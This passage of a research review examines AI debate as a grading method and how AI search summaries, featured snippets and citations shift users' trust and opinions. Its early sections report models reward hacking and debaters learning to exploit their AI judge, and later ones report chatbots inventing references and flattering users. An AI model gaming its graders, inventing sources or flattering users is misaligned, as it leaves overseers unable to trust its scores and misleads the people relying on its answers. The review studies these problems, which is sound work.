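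The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but that group started lower and had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point gap in their final accuracy could be due to chance. And 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two options. Groups did somewhat better when the researchers combined their votes after a debate, going from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate with other people brought no further improvement. Participants who were at least 75% sure after a debate were more accurate, at 74% compared with 61% overall.

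Research on AI judges is relevant here because a reward model is an AI judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's judging accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Using debate to grade millions of training answers automatically could make the grades worse if the judge is too weak.

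Earlier experiments help explain the mixed record. Carro and colleagues report that debate has helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate hasn't consistently beaten letting an AI judge answer directly. This is fairly encouraging for answer systems, because their users rarely see the pages behind an answer. But a debater can correct a selective answer only if it finds the missing evidence, and Rahman's team gave the debaters the references instead of making them search.

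Some researchers now use debate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues call the results the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

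Stronger models may make this harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the capability gap between the supervised model and its supervisor grew. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check, instead of competing to persuade the judge.

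### What the grader can see

The general method for training current models is public, but it doesn't reveal how a particular research agent, a system that searches the web and writes a report, learned to choose its sources. Developers often use human preferences or another AI's grades, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that a model can exploit automatic grades. An outsider would need to know whether the grader saw the pages the agent read but left out, and whether omitting contrary evidence lowered the score. Baidu's published account of its trust score covers a different step, filtering pages before the model writes an answer.

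According to the WebGPT paper, graders saw only the chosen quotations, and their instructions ranked unsupported claims as the worst fault but gave no separate penalty for leaving out contrary evidence. A developer could add one by giving graders a separate list of relevant pages, similar to the lists experts made for *DR. BENCH*. Someone would first have to find the evidence against the popular answer and include it in the list.

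## AI summaries at the top of search results

People who see an AI summary on Google can read it and move on without checking its sources, unlike WebGPT's graders, whom OpenAI paid to compare answers and check their references. Google was putting single answers above its links years before language models wrote them, and experiments on those older formats had already found that one prominent answer can change people's minds.

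### Featured snippets and spoken answers

A *featured snippet* is a passage that Google copies from one web page and shows in a box above the other results. In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) tested snippets on health questions with 96 people. Correct snippets helped participants make more accurate decisions, and incorrect ones led to worse decisions.

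*Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) examined questions that have no correct answer, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The 182 participants had no strong opinion on their topic. Each saw ten results, with the two sides alternating, and the researchers varied which result appeared in the featured snippet, the box at the top. Participants became more supportive by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale after seeing a supportive snippet, and less supportive by 0.28 points after seeing an opposing one. The 0.83-point gap (*d* = 0.70) is a little larger than the one Draws and colleagues found between lists that put all the results from one side first.

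Only 18% of the participants clicked on anything, so whatever changed the others' minds was on the results page itself. Some people also picked up the snippet's reasoning. Of 99 who hadn't already used its type of argument (economic or moral, for example), 32% did so afterwards. The researchers compared this with one in seven, the rate they would expect if all seven types of argument were equally common. The types probably aren't equally common, since economic arguments come up more naturally with intellectual property than with school uniforms. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the box from that of being first, because nobody saw the same result at the top without a box.

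*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports three experiments by Epstein's group with 1,736 Americans, again using the Australian candidates Gillard and Abbott, whom the participants barely knew. Answer boxes shifted voting preferences by up to 38.6%, and people who saw them clicked less and spent less time searching. In the third experiment, people put questions to a simulation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which gives one answer to a question and no list of alternatives. One biased answer shifted preferences by more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%.

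These figures are presumably VMP, as in the group's other work. If half the participants supported the favoured candidate at the start, a 40% shift would raise that support by 20 percentage points, about as much as a whole page of biased results did in 2015.

### One-sided summaries of balanced results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first experiments on AI summaries. In April 2025, the researchers showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic listed the same twelve results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

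About 400 people saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word "AI Overview" at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the twelve results, so it added no new information. GPT-4o had been instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

Participants then rated their attitude (whether drinking raw milk is harmful or beneficial, for example), how likely they were to do it themselves, and their support for a related policy. All the scales had six points. In the table, positive numbers mean more favourable views, and an asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance. (The policy statements proposed restrictions, so the researchers presumably reversed that scale.)

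| Outcome | Benefit summary, compared with none | Harm summary, compared with none | Benefit summary, top compared with middle | Harm summary, top compared with middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (*d* = 0.25) | −0.40 (*d* = −0.27) | +0.15* | −0.26 (*d* = −0.17) |
| Intention | +0.15* | −0.35 (*d* = −0.21) | +0.12* | −0.17* |
| Policy support | +0.06* | −0.34 (*d* = −0.23) | −0.03* | −0.10* |

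The harm summaries changed all three outcomes, but the benefit summaries clearly changed only attitudes. Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries changed all three, but their main test was for any difference among the benefit, harm and no-summary groups, and it can come out positive just because the benefit and harm groups moved apart from each other. The results don't show that harm summaries are more persuasive, because the difference in strength between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance on every outcome.

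The difference between the two versions arguably matters more, since whoever designs the system decides which one people see. On attitudes, that difference was 0.77 points, or about half a standard deviation, even though both versions came from the same twelve results.

Putting the summary at the top had a small extra effect on attitudes and no detectable effect on the other outcomes. Assuming the comparisons with no summary give the two positions equal weight, harm summaries shifted attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle, and benefit summaries by about 0.45 and 0.30. Moving a summary from the top to the middle would therefore preserve about half to two thirds of its effect on attitudes.

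The researchers attribute the results to mental shortcuts and anchoring, the tendency to rely on the first piece of information one sees. The results could also come from differences in what people read. People spent about the same time on the page with or without a summary, so those who read the summary probably read fewer of the twelve results and saw mostly one side of the issue. No group saw the same text without the AI label, so the experiment can't show whether it mattered that an AI had written it.

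The experiment shows how far a slanted summary can shift people's opinions. Real summaries may shift them less, because Google presumably doesn't tell its model to leave out one side. Participants couldn't click on any of the results, and the invented website names gave them little basis for preferring one source to another. They gave their opinions straight after reading, in a study that typically took under five minutes.

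### Familiarity, trust and flattery

Benefit summaries changed attitudes and intentions more among people who said they knew little about the topic. Familiarity made much less difference to the effect of harm summaries. People who trusted AI more in general also tended to shift more, though not on every outcome. Top placement changed attitudes more, but participants trusted the summary about equally wherever it appeared and whichever side it took, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the effect of placement.

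*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preregistered experiment posted in August, reports the opposite role for trust in AI, in that people who already trusted it were less susceptible to slanted information. Participants used an AI search tool that gave them information for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. The tool's tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic (flattering to the user). The slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. People with stronger "machine heuristic" beliefs, roughly the idea that machines are more accurate and impartial than humans, were more susceptible to the slant.

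The disagreement may be due to timing. Xu and colleagues measured trust after people had seen the summary, and those it persuaded might well have reported more trust in AI as a result. The newer experiment reports on trust that people already had. Neither experiment could assign trust at random, so people who trust AI may also differ in other ways, such as how practiced they are at spotting its mistakes.

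The experiments' results are more consistent on prior knowledge. The slant and the flattery both had less effect on people who had come across ranked-choice voting before, just as opinions of familiar candidates were harder to shift in Epstein and Robertson's experiments.

### Hiding AI Overviews from real users

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied people's own searches instead of a mock page. In January and February 2026, 1,065 US adults installed a Chrome extension on their desktop computers and agreed to keep it for two weeks. The planned sample, given in the preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, was about 1,500. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 randomly chosen people, hid AI Overviews from 374, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. When it hid an Overview, the other results moved up to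 fill the space. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

Google produced an Overview for about 41% of the searches. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that covered the revised paper, people made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search when they saw the Overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it. In their ProMarket article, the researchers reported a 39.8% reduction. The share of searches that ended without a click to an outside website rose from 54% to 73%. Clicks on adverts and the number of searches did not change. On searches that had no Overview to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension affected nothing else.

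Earlier Pew figures also showed fewer clicks on ordinary links when a summary appeared. The click rate was 8%, half the rate without a summary (Fortune, 2025). Unlike a comparison with random assignment, this difference could partly reflect the kinds of question for which Google shows summaries more often, since people may click less on those anyway.

The 39.8% figure applies only to searches with an Overview. Across all searches, Agarwal and Sen's first draft gives an average of 0.64 clicks when the extension hid the Overviews and 0.52 when it didn't, a fall of about 19%. This overall fall will grow if Google shows Overviews more often.

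The reduction in clicks came almost entirely from Overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 87% of them appeared. Overviews lower down had no measurable effect on clicks. However, Google chose the position and may put Overviews lower on searches where people want a particular website. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers chose the position, a summary in the middle of the page still changed attitudes.

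People rarely opened the sources that the system chose for the Overviews. Links to these sources received about 8% of all clicks, so most people who went on to read something chose it from the ordinary results.

#### Were the lost clicks worth anything?

Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people pressed the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed on the page. Google has said that the clicks people still make after seeing an Overview are of higher quality, but if Overviews mainly prevented idle clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer and more engaged. The visits that Overviews prevented therefore seem to have been about as engaged as the rest, and people gave up some real reading of sources as well as quick glances.

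People who were shown AI Overviews didn't report a better experience than those who weren't. In a survey at the end, the two groups gave nearly identical ratings, averaging about 4 out of 5, for satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. The estimates were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely. Still, a general rating after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on some searches, particularly since more than half of all searches had no Overview in either group.

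The average person in the unchanged group made 98 searches, so they would have seen roughly 40 Overviews. That was enough to change what they clicked, but the two groups still gave similar answers about how much they trusted AI-generated information.

The effect of AI Overviews on clicks varied more with people's comfort with AI tools than with their trust in AI. Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by about 0.28 per search among people who had said at the start that they were comfortable with such tools, compared with 0.15 among everyone else. The reduction was also larger among people who trusted AI more, but that difference could be due to chance. Overviews also reduced clicks more among people over 37, the median age.

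#### The AI Mode group

People in the AI Mode group clicked through to outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 in the unchanged group. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search even if it contained several questions. The AI Mode group also rated Google much lower, by 1.14 points for satisfaction, 1.15 for the quality of information and 0.87 for ease of finding it.

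Many people in this group removed the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the ratings may be too high. But the extension forced AI Mode on people for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a particular website. People who open it by choice might rate it quite differently. Agarwal and Sen treat this part of the study as exploratory.

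The experiment didn't measure what people learned or believed. People who clicked less may have found the right answer sooner, or left with a wrong one that another page would have corrected. The quality of the Overviews partly determines which happened more often.

### Which pages AI Overviews cite

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. (This is a different Xu from the one who ran the persuasion experiment.) The searches came from Google's lists of trending queries, and about half were on sport. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

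The researchers scored each website's credibility from 0 to 1, using a measure that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.41. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.73, while the first-page results for the same searches averaged 0.61. This is partly because half of the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the citations.

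People seldom read the whole first page, so the researchers also compared the Overviews' sources with only the top-ranked results. The averages for the Overviews vary slightly because each row covers a somewhat different set of searches.

| Ordinary results included | Average score, Overview sources | Average score, ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
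| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Users who rely on the Overview get slightly less credible sources than if they had opened the first result, but much more credible ones than if they had scrolled to the bottom. This comparison covers only the 60% of citations and 49% of first-page links that had credibility scores.

On average, nearly 30% of the websites cited in an Overview did not appear on the first page of search results. These websites scored slightly higher than the others (0.76 against 0.72). When the same query produced an Overview on different days, the two sets of links overlapped by only 16% on average.

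In a September 2026 health audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health questions that OpenAI uses to test AI models. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The pages they cited scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria, such as whether the page had a qualified author, was backed by a recognised institution or disclosed its funding. Overviews also cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer hospitals and government bodies than the ordinary results did.

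The audits conflict less than they seem to, because the differences in the health audit were small and the other audit also found the highest-ranked ordinary results slightly more credible. Aral and colleagues, using broader categories of website, had also found Overviews' sources less credible than ordinary results. How good AI summaries' sources look depends a great deal on which links they are compared with.

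### Why good sources don't make a summary faithful

A summary is *faithful* if the pages it cites support what it says. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a language model to split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and check each claim against all the pages its Overview cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of them, at least one page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. One Overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the pages it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

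The average Overview made 13 claims, so an 11.0% failure rate means an average of about 1.4 unsupported claims per Overview, though 42% had none. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers couldn't read social media posts and some pages, such as weather forecasts, had changed by the time they checked. If the posts supported every claim counted as unsupported in the Overviews that cited social media, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

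Agnoli and colleagues found far weaker support in their health audit, estimating that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that could be checked, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

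The subject can't explain the gap, because health had the best support of any topic in the other audit, at 94.8%. The trending health searches produced only 74 Overviews, whereas HealthBench questions are long and detailed, and support fell as questions became more complex. The health audit's test was also stricter. It appears to have compared each statement with the pages attached to that statement, while the other audit accepted support from any page the Overview cited.

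Credible sources don't guarantee that a model will summarize them faithfully. Even if all the pages behind the head-injury answer had come from leading children's hospitals, the advice to keep the child awake would still have been missing from them. A summary can also be faithful to its source and still be wrong, as GopherCite's answer about Red Bull was.

A rough calculation shows how the two combine. Say that the cited pages support 89% of an Overview's claims, and that the pages are right about 90% of what they support. The share of claims that are both supported and right is then 0.89 × 0.90, or about 80%. Perfect sources would raise this only to 89%, and perfect faithfulness only to 90%. (Some unsupported claims will be true as well, because the model may have learned them in training.)

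Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade AI Overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. They found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an Overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. The credibility of the sources was also barely related to the scores, with correlations of 0.10 on one set of criteria and −0.05 on another.

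The researchers suggest several reasons. The model may answer mostly from its training, or it may write the answer first and then look for pages that seem to match. The pages may also be out of date. Comparing the same model's answers with and without a web search would help distinguish these reasons.

The grading may also explain part of it, because checking sentences against sources can't reveal omissions, which accounted for 89% of the accuracy points Overviews lost. False statements accounted for only 11% but were still a problem. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made one.

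## Valid and invented citations in AI answers

Readers open few of the pages an AI answer cites, so a citation affects most of them just by being there. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* describes a theory that helps explain how this could happen, in which a feature of a page influences people if they notice it and then interpret it. Someone who notices five links under an answer may conclude that the answer is well researched without checking where the links go.

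*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader plans to do. For example, if an AI answer gives a dose of children's fever medicine, the link beside it could lead to a dead page, a page about something else, or a leaflet that is ten years out of date.

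AI models differ widely in how often they invent sources. *Trust, truth and transparency*, an audit of AI answers about surgery, found no invented references from five of nine models, but 34% of Grok 3's references were invented. Some of the invented references had made-up web addresses at respected institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and an accuracy of 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited less often (84.7%) but was more accurate (93.7%).

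### The same nine answers in six versions

For *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral collected Google's AI answers to nine questions in January 2024. Five were policy debates, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime, and four were ordinary searches, such as how often adults need vaccines. That spring, they showed the answers to 4,927 US adults. The sample matched the population fairly well, though only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults.

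Everyone read the same nine texts in random order, so the wording could not explain any difference between groups. One group saw plain AI answers without links. A second saw the text laid out as an ordinary Google featured snippet and learned that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw the AI answers with a different addition: references, coloured highlighting, ratings from other users, or an introductory explanation of how AI search works.

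After each answer, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The researchers reversed the score for "biased", so that a 3 became a 5, and averaged the five scores to get a trust score. Ratings of 6, 6, 3, 4 and 5 would give (6 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 5.2. People also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

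The table compares each version with the plain AI answer. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| Version | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04* | +0.14 |
| References | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| User ratings | +0.02* | +0.02* |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01* | +0.01* |

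These effects are small. References raised the average trust score by about 0.09 points. Based on the published spread of scores, that is a Cohen's *d* of about 0.07.

Li and Aral's main conclusion about the AI label, that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, is less well supported than their other findings. Their main analysis treated all 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine, which exaggerates the certainty of the results. As a check, they reshuffled people among the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. For the label's effect on trust, chance did so 27% of the time. It rarely produced gaps as large as the label's effect on willingness to share (2.4%) or the effect of references on trust (3%). The label also came with a different page layout, which may have contributed to its measured effects.

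### One bad link per answer

Li and Aral compared how much each person trusted answers with valid and invalid references. Everyone in the reference group saw some answers with Google's original links and others in which the researchers had replaced one link with an invalid one. The analysis controlled for each person's general tendency to trust and for how much people generally trusted the answers to each question, so a trusting reader or an uncontroversial topic could not distort the result.

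Answers with a bad link scored only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and willingness to share hardly changed. The published margin of error still allows a loss of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what references had added, so the common summary that "invented references work as well as real ones" goes a little too far. Each answer also had only one replaced link, and nobody saw an answer whose sources were all invented. The replacement was a broken link for five of the questions and a working link to something irrelevant for two. A broken link can look exactly like a working one until someone clicks it.

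The comparison excluded the other two questions because Google's own answers were already faulty. The answer about government policy to fight inflation recommended higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for *deflation*, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still clearly raised trust in this answer, although that title should have given the mistake away. They also clearly raised trust in the answers about whether AI will replace jobs and whether civilian oversight of the police affects crime, but had no clear effect on trust in the answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change.

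People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more. The click counts include every click on the page, even those on the rating scales, so they don't show how many people opened a source.

### Highlighting, ratings and explanations

In the highlighted answers, green meant that Google had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. People saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange.

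Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no version showed green alone. The orange-only answers scored 0.34 points below those with both colours. If orange-only answers made up between a third and a half of the ratings, the two-colour answers must have scored within about 0.04 points of the plain ones, so nearly all the lost trust came from the orange-only version. Some loss of trust was reasonable, because the researchers had put orange on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. The trust scores don't show whether colours like these improve people's decisions.

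Each answer came with a user rating, the percentage of users who had supposedly found AI information on the topic helpful. The percentage was a random number between 65% and 95% in the positive version and between 5% and 35% in the negative version. The negative version lowered trust by 0.21 points compared with the positive one. The table combines the two versions, so its near-zero average does not show this difference.

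The explanation was adapted from Google's description. It listed strengths and weaknesses, and included the claim that drawing on high-quality web results helps to "significantly mitigate" invented or inaccurate information. It had no effect on average, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it.

### Who responded most

References raised trust more among people without a college degree, people who had not worked in technology, and Democrats. These groups trusted AI answers without references less than graduates, technology workers and Republicans did. The effect of references did not differ significantly by how often people used AI, although Li and Aral describe people with little AI experience as more vulnerable to references in their closing discussion.

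People who trusted an AI answer more spent less time on it, which the researchers suggest could mean they read it less critically. The relationship is very weak. Each extra point of trust went with about one second less on a page that took around 50 seconds, and trust explained roughly 0.1% of the variation in time. People may also read an answer faster because they already know it is right. References raised both trust and reading time, so more trust doesn't always come with less reading.

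The setting may have affected all of these ratings. Before starting, participants learned that they might see fictitious information, which probably made them warier than usual. They also hadn't chosen the questions, so they had little reason to open a source out of curiosity.

### Random links on people's own questions

In March 2024, for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice through a website. Participants rated their trust in each short answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to the top pages Google found for the text of the answer, while others saw links left over from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon could cite a page about cooking.

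People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. But unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. This difference makes sense because Ding's participants got only irrelevant links and could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it. Li and Aral's participants would have had to notice one bad link among good ones, often by clicking on it.

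In Ding's study, checking an answer meant holding the mouse over one of its citations. Participants checked just under 10% of the answers with citations (193 of 1,976), but 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. Someone who found one absurd link may well have distrusted later answers, which could explain how rare checks lowered average trust.

People trusted answers less when they checked the citations. Those who checked a random citation gave an average trust rating of 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no citations. People chose whether to check, so those who did may have already doubted the answer, or seeing the bad link may have destroyed the trust that the citation had created. Ding and colleagues prefer the first explanation, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

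A small interview-style study, *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), had similar findings. The researchers watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but people felt no need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources that Copilot had used. Product design may contribute to the problem. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), which covers 1,517 references in nine AI systems, concludes that many designs reduce references to "static decorations".

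### Adding "I'm not sure"

A system might get people to open a source by admitting doubt. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study for a November 2025 workshop. People answered obscure quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its answers began with "I'm not sure", and some cited an unrelated page.

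People opened the source for 70% of the answers that began with the phrase and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers whose citation matched and 16% of those whose citation didn't. Across all answers, checked or not, the phrase lowered acceptance from 60% to 50% when the citation was unrelated and from 63% to 57% when it matched.

The study had only six participants, so its findings are only suggestive. Oddly, the averages imply that when people did not open the source, they accepted about 99% of answers with an unrelated citation but only 62% of those with a matching one, though they had no way of knowing which was which. Sohn and colleagues don't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so it isn't clear whether the lower acceptance was an improvement.

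### Citations and users' votes

Users' choices between AI answers can become training data, so developers have a practical reason to care whether bad citations put users off. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing two AI answers to their own questions. Users preferred answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations correlated with users' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). In their statistical model, an answer one unit ahead on either kind would win about 57% of the votes. These are correlations, so people may have liked something else about heavily cited answers.

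Experts who can look at the sources seem harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions. A typical increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning, although experts slightly preferred a wider variety of sources. In a second set of 169 comparisons, a typical increase in mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list went with a drop of about 10 points. Readers can see such mismatches without opening the sources, so this result doesn't show that experts noticed when a source failed to support a claim. The four AI judges tested did not penalise mismatches to a comparable degree. If a developer used judges like these to grade a model's answers in training, the grades would do little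 to discourage such mistakes.

### Newer experiments with weaker effects

The largest newer experiment did not clearly reproduce the effect of references on trust. In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults who use AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, some showed how confident the chatbot was, and some had neither. People did not trust answers with source icons reliably more than answers with neither.

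This is weak evidence against Li and Aral, though. The published statistics imply that only about 520 people saw each of those two versions, and each person rated a single answer. An effect as small as Li and Aral's would probably not show up in groups of that size. The sources were also icons in a picture, so nobody could open them.

Warren and colleagues tested high-confidence labels, which Li and Aral had not, and found that confidence labels affected how accurate people thought an answer was. On a five-point scale, people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so a label that the researchers had assigned at random affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of a blood pressure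 drug five times the correct one. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust.

In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people research a debated topic with a working AI search tool. They compared four ways of displaying sources with a version that hid them, and also found that sources had little effect on perceived credibility. Source cards that were always visible drew about 25 mouse-overs per person, but people clicked on fewer than one source each on average, whatever the layout. Showing the sources in a sidebar seemed to increase people's agreement with the claim they were researching, though it did not clearly make the answers seem more credible. That result needs to be replicated, because the study made many comparisons and averaged under 80 people per version. *Seeing to Think?*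 (2026) compared source layouts with one another and also found no significant differences in trust.

*PaperTrail* (2026) measured reliance as well as trust. It tested an interface that breaks an AI answer about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface (*d* = 0.44), but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. Li and Aral's participants never had to act on an answer, so that study can't show whether a bad link would have led to worse decisions.

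## Explanations and sources when the answer is right or wrong

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations and sources changed how often people went along with an AI's right and wrong answers. Participants read the AI's answer before committing to their own. An explanation here means the supporting details a model gives for its answer. These details may have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer, although nine of the 16 people in the first study took them at least partly as an account of that process.

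### Sixteen people thinking aloud

In June 2024, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in maths. Participants said what they were thinking as they worked. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it gave, but they weren't supposed to search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with 33 of those replies. It was wrong in 13 attempts, and they agreed with nine of those replies. They were about as confident in the nine wrong answers (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as in the 33 right ones (5.97).

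Participants then repeated the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 repeats, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in only eight. With so few people, these numbers are only suggestive, but the follow-up prompts seem to have raised participants' confidence more often than they corrected their answers.

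Checking sources looked more promising. Over the two rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. One puzzle involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake by checking the sources. But in four of the 30 cases where people looked at sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

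### Eight versions of an answer

In the preregistered main experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system called "Theta". One question was whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or the bottom of the Mariana Trench (the correct answer is the trench).

Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. In each set of four, one answer came alone, one had a paragraph of explanation, one had three clickable links, and one had both. The researchers randomly assigned these versions to the questions. Participants knew that Theta could make mistakes, but not that half of its answers were wrong. Nobody told them how they were doing.

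| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Final answers correct | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

(The last row averages the right answers people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected.)

In the first column, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers took 32 surprising facts from children's books, tested them on 50 people, and kept 12 questions that fewer than half got right. Theta's wrong answers therefore tended to match what people already believed.

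Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0. The 6.2-point rise could be due to chance, so Kim and colleagues' claim that sources affected reliance on right and wrong answers differently is better supported than their claim that sources increased reliance on right ones.

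Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, nearly as high as for a bare answer with neither. However, a bare answer is a rather artificial comparison, since chatbots usually include an explanation even when users don't ask for one. When answers already included an explanation, adding sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to a still high 76.9% and hardly changed acceptance of right ones.

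Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, people wanted to ask one 65% of the time without an explanation and 28% of the time with one. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that people often don't put effort into engaging with an explanation and instead judge it by features such as fluency.

### Which version is best?

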